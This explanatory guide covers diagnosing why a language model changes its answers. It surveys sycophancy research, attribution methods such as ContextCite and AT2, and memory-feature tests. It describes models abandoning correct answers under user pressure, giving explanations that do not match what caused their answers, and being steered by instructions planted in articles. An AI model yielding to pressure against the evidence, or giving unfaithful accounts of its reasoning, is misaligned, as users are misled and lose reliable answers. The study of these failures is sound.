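Tran did not test rival answers backed by reasons, but *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) did. It compared simply repeating an answer with six kinds of appeal, such as evidence, logic and emotion, over three turns. In two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, repeating a wrong answer overturned 32 per cent of right answers, and adding evidence raised this to 41 per cent. Repeating the right answer corrected 78 per cent of wrong answers, and adding evidence raised this to 86 per cent. In seven small open models, adding reasons made no difference or made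 the messages slightly less effective. Another language model wrote most of the appeals, including the "evidence" for wrong answers. The stronger models apparently responded to the reasons, but a change after a reasoned message doesn't show that the reasons were sound.

### Giving the model room to reconsider

Tran asked for brief answers, which may have prevented some corrections. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then sent them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the models could write before choosing again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points under the short limit, which was within the margin of error,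 and rose by 5.7 points under the long one.

Forks therefore need the same reply limit and reasoning setting as the original conversation.

Lee gives a rule for when an objection helps on average. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the objection repairs and *k* the share of right answers that it overturns, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

Accuracy rises when the starting accuracy, *a*, is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with the longer limit, the threshold is 76 per cent. The model started at 66 per cent, so the objection raised its accuracy. Tran's counts for the empty challenge give a threshold of 20 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B started above that, at 59.5 per cent, and fell to 30 per cent.

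Reply length can't explain all of that difference, because Lee used other models and multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. But random switching would affect right and wrong answers about equally, and Qwen3-4B abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, so some of the corrections probably came from solving the question again.

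### From FlipFlop to repeated pressure

In 2023, Laban and colleagues tested objections of this kind in the FlipFlop experiment, which covered ten models and seven tasks. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46 per cent of the models' classifications on average. Those models are now old, so the figure is not a useful estimate for a current one.

SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that challenges models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with four levels of rebuttal. According to *FIGS* (2026), the first level contradicts the answer, and the later levels add, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. SycEval calls a change from wrong to right "progressive" and one from right to wrong "regressive", but counts both as sycophancy. *FIGS* criticises this because a model that corrects a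 mistake after a valid challenge has done what it should. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) cites SycEval's overall rate of 58.19 per cent, but that figure includes both harmful and useful changes.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that such benchmarks also hold constant the wording of the objection and whether it names an answer. Those choices have large effects in Tran's data, so two benchmarks can give very different rates for the same model.

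Users often object more than once. He and colleagues sent the same follow-up nine times in a row. On mathematical word problems, "You are wrong" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41 per cent to 29 per cent at its lowest point. In a control that only repeated the question, accuracy moved by less than 3 points. They then modelled the process as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a change depends only on whether the current answer is right. In the long run, accuracy settles at

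p(wrong to right) / [p(wrong to right) + p(right to wrong)]

This is the same expression as Lee's threshold. Accuracy moves towards it whether it starts above or below. On a very hard test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10 per cent and gained about 2 percentage points from repeated objections. He and colleagues suggest that random switching may explain the gain, so a rise in accuracy under pressure doesn't prove that the model found its mistakes.

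Other tests record when the change happens. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses two measures, Turn of Flip for how long a model keeps its position and Number of Flip for how often its position changes. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to how people argue, but each model receives different messages, so it is harder to tell which message caused the change.

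Reasoning before answering helps models keep correct answers when challenged, though some benefit more than others. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) sent eight kinds of challenge, in random order, to nine reasoning models that had answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B gave a wrong answer at some point on 30 of 621 questions, and Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the two most effective challenges for every model. Claims of expertise were the least effective overall, while "Most people disagree with this" worked particularly well on Claude 4.5.

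In the most common pattern of change, the model gave wrong answers for at least two rounds and later returned to the right one. The last answer in a long argument can therefore match the first even if the model changed its answer several times in between. An investigator should fork the conversation at the turn where the answer first changed, then at any later turn where it changed again.

### Tests of frontier models

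Huang and Zhang ran the most recent large comparison in October 2026, on eleven closed models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They used about 760,000 replays, many of them on 240 short moral scenarios. In these, the model first judged an action wrong or acceptable, and the user then either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the judgement without stating an opinion.

The models' rankings on one kind of message were almost unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of −0.01 across ten models. (This excludes GPT-6 Astra, which was added too late for the calculation.) The table shows how much two of the messages raised the rate of changed judgements above the control.

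| Model | Fairly confident opposite opinion | Hedged dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

A published sycophancy score is weak evidence of whether a particular message changed a particular answer. A score based on stated opinions may rank the models in a completely different order from one based on replies like "I don't think so". The moral scenarios have no agreed correct answers, so these figures measure changes in answers, not errors.

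Huang and Zhang also replaced each model's usual first answer with one it had given in only a minority of earlier draws. Nearly all the models tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of the user's message. So when a model says "yes" and then switches to "no" after an objection, "no" may simply be its usual answer. The re-ask fork can reveal this, but a transcript alone can't.

### Influence and firmness

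An objection may fail to change an answer because it had little influence or because the model strongly preferred that answer. A rate of changed answers mixes the two. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate them by using log-odds. If the model gives answer A the probability p(A) and the rival B the probability p(B), its lead for A is

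log p(A) − log p(B)

with natural logarithms. A lead of zero means that the two are equally likely. The lead before the message measures firmness, and the amount the message takes away measures influence, which Yao and colleagues call the push. B can become the most likely answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers, and a message shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the rival.

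| Lead before the message | Probability of the first answer | Lead after the message | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 73% |

The same influence changes the model's preferred answer when the preference is weak but not when it is strong. Even when the preference is strong, though, the rival answer appears in 27 per cent of randomly sampled replies after the message, up from 5 per cent, so a shift too small to change the preferred answer can still explain one changed reply.

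An investigator can estimate both quantities from forks without access to log probabilities. In the earlier example, the re-ask gave 19 "yes" and 1 "no", a lead of log(19/1), or 2.9. The empty challenge gave 5 and 15, a lead of log(5/15), or −1.1. The objection's influence was therefore about 4. This estimate is rough because one or two replies can change it a lot when a count is near zero. If the re-ask had given 20 and 0, the ratio would be infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count, which gives a lead of 3.7.

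Yao and colleagues measured these quantities in 13 versions of open models, mainly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, its influence was fairly similar for firm and loose answers, so firm answers survived much more often. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, it overturned between 61 and 100 per cent of right answers in the versions trained as assistants. In most of those versions, firm answers survived little more often than loose ones. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was an exception and changed about a quarter of its firmest answers.

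The calculation with a fixed shift of 2 is a simplification. A message's influence can be larger when the answer is firmer, so the investigator has to measure it in the conversation under study.

Frontier models seem to depend more on how firmly they hold their first answer. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 first answers to each scenario and found that a mild opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's answers were split than when all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where its answers were most divided. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers at any level of uncertainty. Yao and colleagues looked only at the first token of short answers, without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

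Their work also suggests a fork in which the user's message mentions the rival answer without endorsing it, such as "One possibility is that they're unsafe." When placed before a question, the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the influence of a professor's statement that the answer was B. The fork can show whether the user's original message changed the model's answer because the user endorsed the rival answer or partly because the message mentioned it.

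### When changing the answer is reasonable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or inferred view even when that makes its answer less accurate. A changed answer alone doesn't establish sycophancy. If the user points out that the model misread the name of a medicine, the model should check again. If the user says only "I think that's wrong", the model has much less evidence, but the objection may still be informative because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

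Log-odds can measure how much an objection should lower a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose users object to 40 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. An objection is then four times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it should lower the log-odds that the answer is right by the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. If the log-odds were 0.5 before the objection, they fall to about −0.9, and the model should change its answer. If they were 3, they fall to about 1.6, and the model should keep its answer and perhaps explain it better. Nobody diagnosing one conversation will know the real percentages, but the calculation shows why the same objection can justify changing a doubtful answer but not a well-supported one.

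The lead that Yao and colleagues measure can't simply replace those odds, because a model may strongly favour an answer even when there is little reason to trust it. On a general-knowledge test, assistant versions typically gave their chosen option a probability of 0.89 or more, but they were right between 57 and 71 per cent of the time.

A mirrored fork can help identify sycophancy even when the investigator doesn't know the right answer. One set of forks starts from the model's "yes" and adds "They aren't safe together". The other starts from a replay in which the model said "no" and adds "They are safe together". If the model switches in both, it is following the user, and at least one switch must be a mistake. If it switches only from "yes" to "no", a preference for "no" is a better explanation, and that preference could come from knowledge or from general caution.

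The comparison can be more direct when the right answer is known. On a set of difficult academic questions, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 85 per cent of corrections and gave up 51 per cent of its right answers under misleading pressure. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99 per cent and gave up 97 per cent, so it changed its answer almost every time, whether the message was correct or misleading. After that model was trained only to resist misleading messages, it gave up 7 per cent of its right answers but accepted only 14 per cent of corrections. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be ignoring good corrections as well as bad ones.

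The text of the new reply also provides some evidence. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated the answer and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working. If the reply contains a new calculation or cites a specific interaction between the medicines, someone can check it. An apology is weak evidence either way. In Lee's tests with full replies, OLMo-2 7B began 80 per cent of its replies to general-knowledge questions by conceding to the user, yet it abandoned only 20 per cent of its right answers.

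## Finding which part of the conversation caused the change

If the model answers "no" in every fork, even when the user agrees with its original "yes", the cause is probably earlier in the context. It may be an instruction, a pasted document, a tool result or a mistake in one of the model's own replies. The product may also have removed relevant text when it shortened the conversation.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets "yes". Over the next 64 messages, the user pastes a patient leaflet, mentions a kidney problem and asks about doses. The user then repeats the original question word for word and gets "no". If replays show that both answers are stable, the investigator has to find out which of the 64 messages caused the change.

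### Halving the transcript

The quickest search removes half of the suspected messages at a time:

1. Remove all 64 messages and replay the repeated question 20 times. If the answer doesn't return to "yes", the cause isn't among them.
2. Put the messages back, remove the first 32 and replay 20 times.
3. If the answer returns to "yes", "no" depends on something in the removed half, so put that half back and search inside it. If the answer stays "no", leave that half out and search the other one.
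4. Repeat with half of the remaining suspects until only one message is left.

Each round halves the 64 suspect messages, so finding a single cause takes six rounds, or 120 replays after the initial check. Testing every message separately would take 1,280 replays. If the search ends at a long document, the investigator can search its paragraphs the same way.

Two more sets of replays check the result. The first removes only the suspected message from the full conversation, and the second keeps that message and removes the remaining 63.

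| Only this message removed | Only this message kept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to "yes" | Stays "no" | This message caused the change |
| Stays "no" | Stays "no" | Another message is also enough |
| Returns to "yes" | Returns to "yes" | This message works only together with another |
| Stays "no" | Returns to "yes" | The search took a wrong turn, or many messages each contribute a little |

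Halving fails when the influence is spread over the whole conversation. If the 64 messages contribute equally and together raise the log-odds of "no" from −1.6 to 1.6, the share of "no" replies rises from 17 per cent without them to 83 per cent with them. Removing either half gives 50 per cent, so there is no basis for choosing which half to search next.

Unstable answers can also lead an investigator to search the wrong part of the conversation. Suppose the model answers "no" in 70 per cent of replies when the cause is present and 40 per cent when it is absent. An investigator who goes by the majority of 20 replies will choose the wrong half about 9 per cent of the time. Over six rounds, the chance of at least one wrong choice is about four in ten. More replays in each round reduce this risk.

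### Removing one part at a time

Leave-one-out ablation costs more but gives every part a score. The parts can be messages, paragraphs or, as in Anthropic's tests of its own system prompts, single lines. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of part sᵢ as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

where R is the reply, Q the question and C the rest of the context. If removing the leaflet lowers the probability of the reply from 0.6 to 0.2, the leaflet's score is log 3, or 1.1. A negative score means that the part made the reply less likely.

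This calculation requires a model that can return the probability of a reply the investigator supplies, and it takes one run for each part plus one for the full context. Without that access, the investigator can replay each shortened context repeatedly and compare the counts. With 64 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, about three parts will appear to matter by chance, so the highest-scoring parts need new replays.

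The choice of R matters too. Removing part of the conversation may make the exact wording "No, avoid combining them" less likely even though the model still warns against the combination in other words. It is safer to score only the words that give the answer, or to measure how the removal changes the likelihood of "no" relative to "yes".

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied leave-one-out testing to 237 conversations, chosen because a model had done worse in them than when it received the same task in a single message. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", resent the user's later messages unchanged and let the model write its later replies again. In 64 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result. On average, 58 per cent of the replacements made no difference, 32 per cent helped and 11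 per cent made the result worse. The distance between the replaced reply and the final question was almost unrelated to the effect, so checking only the most recent messages is a poor shortcut.

The 64 per cent figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. Li and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly and compared about six edited replays of each with the one original run. If replaying a conversation unchanged improved the result 10 per cent of the time, six replays would produce at least one improvement by chance in 47 per cent of conversations. They used temperature zero, but when they repeated 60 of the largest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs. An investigator should therefore replay the unedited conversation as often as the edited one.

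Having the model rewrite its later replies after the edit measures the full effect of the original mistake. Keeping those replies as recorded measures only the mistake's direct effect on the final answer, because they may repeat it. For example, if the model misread a dose early on and repeated the mistake in five later replies, deleting only the first mention leaves five copies in the context.

### When two passages are each enough

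Copies of the same information are the main weakness of leave-one-out testing. In the medicines example, the product may also have run a web search that returned a page with the same warning as the leaflet. The replays might look like this:

| Context | "No" replies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Leaflet and web page both present | 19 |
| Leaflet removed | 19 |
| Web page removed | 19 |
| Both removed | 2 |

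Removing only one of the two passages has no effect because the other is enough to produce "no". An investigator who only removed one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Testing every pair among 64 messages would mean 2,016 combinations and more than 40,000 replays. It takes fewer replays to look for passages that make the same claim and remove them together. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicates before any leave-one-out test for this reason. The halving search also works when either of two passages is enough to cause the change, because it leaves out any half that makes no difference. It discards one of the passages and finds the other. Repeating the search without the passage it found then identifies the one it discarded.

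The report should then say that either passage alone was enough to change the answer, so neither was necessary. An investigator who needs to know which one changed the answer first can find out by forking the conversation at the turns where each passage entered.

### Deleting text and replacing it

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" means John. Messages in a conversation often depend on each other in the same way. If the investigator deletes the model's "yes" but keeps the user's "Are you sure?", the user is questioning an answer that isn't there. The model may respond differently because the conversation no longer makes sense, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the difference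 to the "yes".

Replacing the text is often a better test. The investigator can swap the leaflet for a document of similar length on another subject. Better still, the investigator can keep the leaflet and change only the sentence that warns against the combination. If the answer then returns to "yes", the warning itself mattered, not just the presence of a medical document.

Replacement also helps separate the effects of content and length. Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", either once per reply or repeated until it matched the original length. In 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points out of 100 with the short version and 6.8 with the long one, so shortening the context doesn't explain the improvement. But a long string of "Acknowledged" is itself strange text, so an investigator can be more confident in a result when two different replacements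 produce it.

### Scoring many parts at once with ContextCite

ContextCite removes many parts at random and estimates the influence of each from the combined results. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into *d* parts, usually sentences. Describe each shortened version by a list *v*, in which vᵢ is 1 if part *i* stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Create *n* shortened versions, keeping each part with a probability of one half.
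3. Calculate f(v), the probability of the original reply given each version, and convert it to log-odds, g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))].
4. Fit a linear model, ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, and use the weights as scores.

The fit uses a method called LASSO, which chooses *b* and the weights to minimise

(1/2n) Σⱼ (g(vⱼ) − ĝ(vⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the linear model predicts the results. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works well when only a few parts matter, and it greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence context were enough.

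For example, suppose *b* is −3 and the weights are 4 for the leaflet, 1.5 for the user's remark about kidneys and zero for everything else. With both present, the log-odds of "no" are 2.5, which is a probability of 92 per cent. Removing only the leaflet lowers the probability to 18 per cent, while removing only the remark lowers it to 73 per cent.

Random removal partly solves the problem of the leaflet and the web page. About half of the shortened versions lack the web page, and in those the leaflet makes a large difference. With the rates from the earlier table, each passage would get a weight of about 2.6 before the penalty, while leave-one-out testing gives both a score of zero. The linear model still fits badly, because it predicts "no" in 29 per cent of replies when both passages are missing, while the true figure is 10 per cent. With five copies of the warning, only about one of 32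 random versions would lack them all, so the method could easily miss them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The "top-*k* drop" is the fall in the log probability of the reply after removing the *k* highest-scoring parts. The "linear datamodeling score" is the rank correlation between the actual effects of random removals and the effects predicted from the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes both measures. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 shortened versions matched or beat the alternatives. One alternative was to average the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. This worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

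Tests with planted instructions are closer to a diagnosis because the researchers knew what had changed the reply. They hid instructions in articles and checked whether ContextCite ranked them first. It did for 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3-mini, it did for 90 per cent of a set of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of a small set of computer-optimised ones. The paper's summary of "more than 95%" therefore holds only for Llama-3-8B. Planted instructions are also easy to find, since each is usually a single strong cause.

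Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article that contained a planted instruction to refuse. ContextCite gave its highest score to a different sentence, about a protester who had set himself on fire. The researchers counted this as a miss, but ContextCite had probably found the real cause, because the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted instruction.

The method can miss an influence that passes through an earlier sentence of the same reply. Suppose the model writes, "Both medicines thin the blood. You shouldn't combine them." The second sentence follows from the first, so its probability may stay high even after the leaflet is removed. Scoring the first sentence as well, or letting the model write whole new replies, avoids this problem.

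An investigator who can't see reply probabilities can estimate f(v) by replaying each shortened version 20 times, again adding 0.5 to each count. This takes 640 replays, half as many as leave-one-out testing of 64 messages.

### Cheaper methods and what they lose

AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out scoring in three main ways. It reuses calculations for the text before the removed part, which made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice. It scores paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the most influential ones. It can also compute the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion version, and scores from a 1-billion version correlated at 0.88.

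Together these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster but lowered average precision, a measure of how near the top the ranking placed passages that people had marked as important, by 10 per cent. That drop is only a rough guide to how much worse a diagnosis would be, because people mark passages that support an answer, which may not be the ones that produced it. Scoring paragraphs first can also discard two passages that are each sufficient on their own, if they are in different paragraphs. The small-model shortcut works less well when the small model is from a different family, and outsiders have no other option for most closed services.

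*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that scores parts of the conversation without having to remove them again for each reply. It uses the model's attention heads, components that each assign their own attention weights. Some heads' weights indicate influence better than others, so AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head from a set of training examples. To score a part, it multiplies the attention each head gives that part by the head's θ, then adds up the results.

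Training AT2 took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a reply took less than half the time of a single run, and the scores were about as good as those from methods that need 32 runs or more. It is worthwhile for someone who has to explain thousands of replies from one open model, but hardly for a single diagnosis.

| Method | Cost for 64 parts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
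| Halving | 120 replays | Goes wrong when answers are unstable or causes are spread out |
| Leave-one-out | 65 probability calculations, or 1,280 replays | Misses causes that have a duplicate |
| ContextCite | About 32 probability calculations, or 640 replays | Can miss causes with many duplicates |
| AT2 | Less than one run, after training | Needs the model's attention weights |

In conversations, all of these methods can stop at an intermediate step. The final "no" may depend mostly on the model's own summary from ten messages earlier, which came from the leaflet. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) addresses this by repeating the attribution. Its program finds the earlier turns that a statement depends on most. If one of them is a reply by the model, the program traces what that reply depended on, and it continues until it reaches a user message or the system prompt. For a tool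 result, it goes back to the request that the model sent to the tool.

In one example, an airline's assistant promises a full refund under the customer's insurance. Single-step attribution points to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Repeated attribution leads back to the customer's statement about a health problem. Across four open models, single-step attribution found 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources, while repeated attribution found 82 to 94 per cent.

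Other language models wrote the reference answers for that test, and people checked samples of them. The figures therefore measure agreement with a plausible account of where information came from, not whether removing a source would have changed the reply. Tokengeist can also trace a closed model's conversation by having an open model read it, but the attention it traces is then the open model's. Tokengeist's results are useful for choosing which parts of a conversation to test by replacement.

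### How long conversations change answers

Models often do worse when a task arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the full instructions either in one message or gradually over several. Performance was lower with gradual instructions, by an average of 39 per cent according to the abstract or 35 per cent according to a figure caption. They attribute most of the drop to lower reliability and a smaller part to reduced ability, and report that models don't recover after going wrong in a conversation.

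The problem remains in newer models. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 627 tasks and found a loss of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the smaller Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the best score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss. In both studies the model lacked some of the information at the start, so the figures don't show that length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy may fall less in a conversation whose first message contains all the information.

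The model's own replies explain part of the loss. When Li and colleagues replaced all of the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software functions but fell by 13 on programming tasks, perhaps because the model needed the code it had already written. DeepSeek V3.2's scores fell by 15 points overall. Replacing a model's earlier replies is therefore a useful way to test whether they contributed to the loss, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem.

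Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model can still do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) offers some indirect support. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in long conversations as they do with a single complete message, and the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. The models evidently still had the ability, although training may also have taught them to ignore their earlier mistakes.

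An investigator can test both possibilities in a particular conversation by writing a message that restates the question and all the relevant facts, then sending it in a fork of the conversation and in a new session. If the model answers "yes" in both, it had probably misunderstood or overlooked something when the facts were scattered through the conversation. If it answers "yes" in the new session but still answers "no" in the fork, the earlier text is interfering.

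### Restoring text that dropped out

Removing messages can't reveal the cause if the answer changed because a message was already missing. For example, the user may have written at the start that the medicines are for external use only, and the product may have cut that message when the conversation grew too long. In that case, removing any of the remaining text won't bring back "yes".

The investigator has to compare the contexts the model received for the two answers and list what is in the first but not in the second. To test whether losing this text affected the answer, the investigator can put it back in its original place and replay the question. If the later context is too long for that, the investigator can instead remove the same text from the older, shorter context and check whether "yes" becomes "no".

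Some products replace old messages with a summary, which can lose a qualification or add a mistake. To test whether this caused the change, an investigator can replace the summary with the original messages and, in a separate test, correct only the doubtful sentence in the summary. If neither edit changes the answer, the summary probably isn't the cause. A user who has only the visible transcript can't run these tests, but can restate the fact that may be missing and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the fact affects the answer, but the product may not have dropped it.

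### Testing the model's own explanation

Asking the model why it changed its answer can provide a useful lead, since the reply may name a passage that the investigator overlooked. But the model generates this explanation like any other reply, from the text in its context, and nothing ensures that it matches what produced the earlier answer. The question also assumes that there was a reason for the change, and the model can offer a convincing one even if replays show that the original "no" was an unusual draw.

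A citation also may not show what caused the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish between sources that support a statement and sources that cause the model to make it. If the model learned in training that the two medicines interact, it may cite the leaflet even though it would have said "no" without the leaflet. Some citations don't support the statement either. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel point to earlier research that found frequent unsupported statements and inaccurate citations in search services such as Bing Chat.

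A model's statements about changing its mind can also differ from what it does. The model in Lee's tests, for example, conceded to users but usually kept its right answers. The reasoning a model writes before answering needs testing too. AT2 treats its sentences as further parts to remove and measures which ones affect the final reply.

To test a model's explanation, the investigator should ask for it in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't enter the context under study. Asking twenty times shows whether the model gives the same reason each time. The investigator then replaces the passage the model names. If the model gives a leaflet's warning as its reason for changing its answer to "no", but still answers "no" in 19 of 20 replays without the warning, the warning wasn't necessary for the change. The investigator should check whether another passage has the same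 effect before rejecting the explanation entirely.

Explanations can also leave out a real influence. Suppose "no" appears in 19 of 20 replays with the leaflet and in 2 of 20 without it, but the model's reasoning mentions the leaflet in only 6 of the 19. One or two of the other 13 replies might have been "no" without the leaflet, but most would not. An investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would probably have missed the leaflet's influence.

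## Checking stored memory and retrieved text

Suppose the user asks about the two medicines on Monday and the model answers yes. On Friday the user starts a new session with the same question, and the model answers no. The new session has no earlier messages to remove or replace. Apart from the system prompt, the two contexts can differ only in what the product added: a memory entry, part of an old chat or a page from a web search.

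### How a remark becomes a memory

A memory system extracts short statements from a conversation, usually by having a language model write them, and stores them. When the user asks something later, the system retrieves the statements that seem relevant, formats them and puts them into the context. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and tests three commercial systems that developers can add to their products. Mem0 stores plain-text notes, Zep stores memories as a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period a memory covers.

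In the tests on moral questions, Mem0 reduced conversations of up to eight messages to an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens. If the extraction step drops a qualification, later sessions won't have it unless the product also searches the old chat.

Products also differ in how they select stored memories. Based on system prompts that outsiders have extracted, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that add a fixed set of memories to the system prompt of every conversation. ChatGPT is now more selective, so a memory in the user's list may have been in the context on one day and missing on the other.

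### What a user can see and switch off

The main chat products can all draw on saved notes and past chats. ChatGPT can also use files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. In Claude, searching past chats is a separate feature for paid plans, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to view, edit and delete saved information in Gemini. Google is gradually releasing a switch that turns off personalization for a single chat.

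| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the user can read and edit | A summary or a list of saved memories, depending on the account | A list of topics | Saved information |
| Switch for one chat | "Unpersonalized" temporary chat | "Memory" in the "+" menu | "Personal Intelligence" in the Tools menu |
| What the switch removes | Memory, custom instructions and plugins | Memory and searches of past chats | Past chats, saved instructions and connected apps |

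In Claude too, the user has to make this choice before the first message.

A temporary chat in ChatGPT may still use memory, because OpenAI offers a personalized version that can read existing memories. Notebookcheck found this option on a free account in Germany on August 29, 2026, although OpenAI's release notes had listed only paid plans. Claude's incognito chats don't use memory, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says they can still use the preferences and styles in the user's profile.

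Deleting something in one place often leaves a copy in another. In ChatGPT, deleting either a saved memory or the chat it came from leaves the other in place. Claude's memory entries also remain after the chats are deleted. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the source.

The subject of the question can narrow the search for the cause. By default, Claude doesn't save information about a user's health to memory, so a remark about medicines should be there only if the user has allowed sensitive topics. Claude could still find the original conversation by searching past chats.

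### Running the memory test

Before changing anything, the investigator should copy every memory entry and custom instruction, because some memory settings delete information. In Claude, "Reset memory" permanently erases the entries, while "Pause memory" keeps them. If a ChatGPT user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, though the chats themselves remain.

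The test then has six steps, each with several new chats:

1. Ask the question with memory on.
2. Ask it with memory off.
3. Ask it in a temporary chat without personalization.
4. Turn memory back on, remove the suspected entry and ask again.
5. Replace the entry with its opposite, then with an irrelevant one of similar length.
6. Restore the original entry and repeat the first step.

In ChatGPT, a personalized temporary chat works best for the steps that need memory, because it reads memories without creating or updating any. An ordinary chat with memory on may store the test itself. Claude saves topics as the user chats, so a Claude user should check the saved topics between repeats and delete any new ones.

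If the answer stays "no" with memory off but becomes "yes" in the unpersonalized temporary chat, the investigator should check custom instructions and plugins before memory.

Suppose the suspected entry is "User has heard that these two medicines are dangerous together", and the replies come out like this:

| Context | "No" replies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Memory on | 17 |
| Memory off | 3 |
| Unpersonalized temporary chat | 3 |
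| Entry removed | 4 |
| Entry changed to "safe together" | 2 |
| Entry changed to "User has heard that the library is closing" | 4 |
| Original entry restored | 18 |

These counts suggest that the content of the entry caused the "no" replies. If the library entry had also produced 17 "no" replies, the cause would be another entry or the instructions that accompany memory, since turning memory off removes those too. If "safe together" had produced as many "no" replies as "dangerous together", any mention of the combination might be making the model cautious, whatever the user believed. The last row is a check for changes in the service during the test.

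That is 140 chats, which is a lot to do by hand, but a few are enough if the effect is large. If all five chats with the entry give "no" and all five without it give "yes", the interval for the difference in the rate of "no" answers runs from 0.39 to 1. If four of the five with the entry and one of the five without it give "no", the interval runs from about zero to 0.83, so the user would need more chats.

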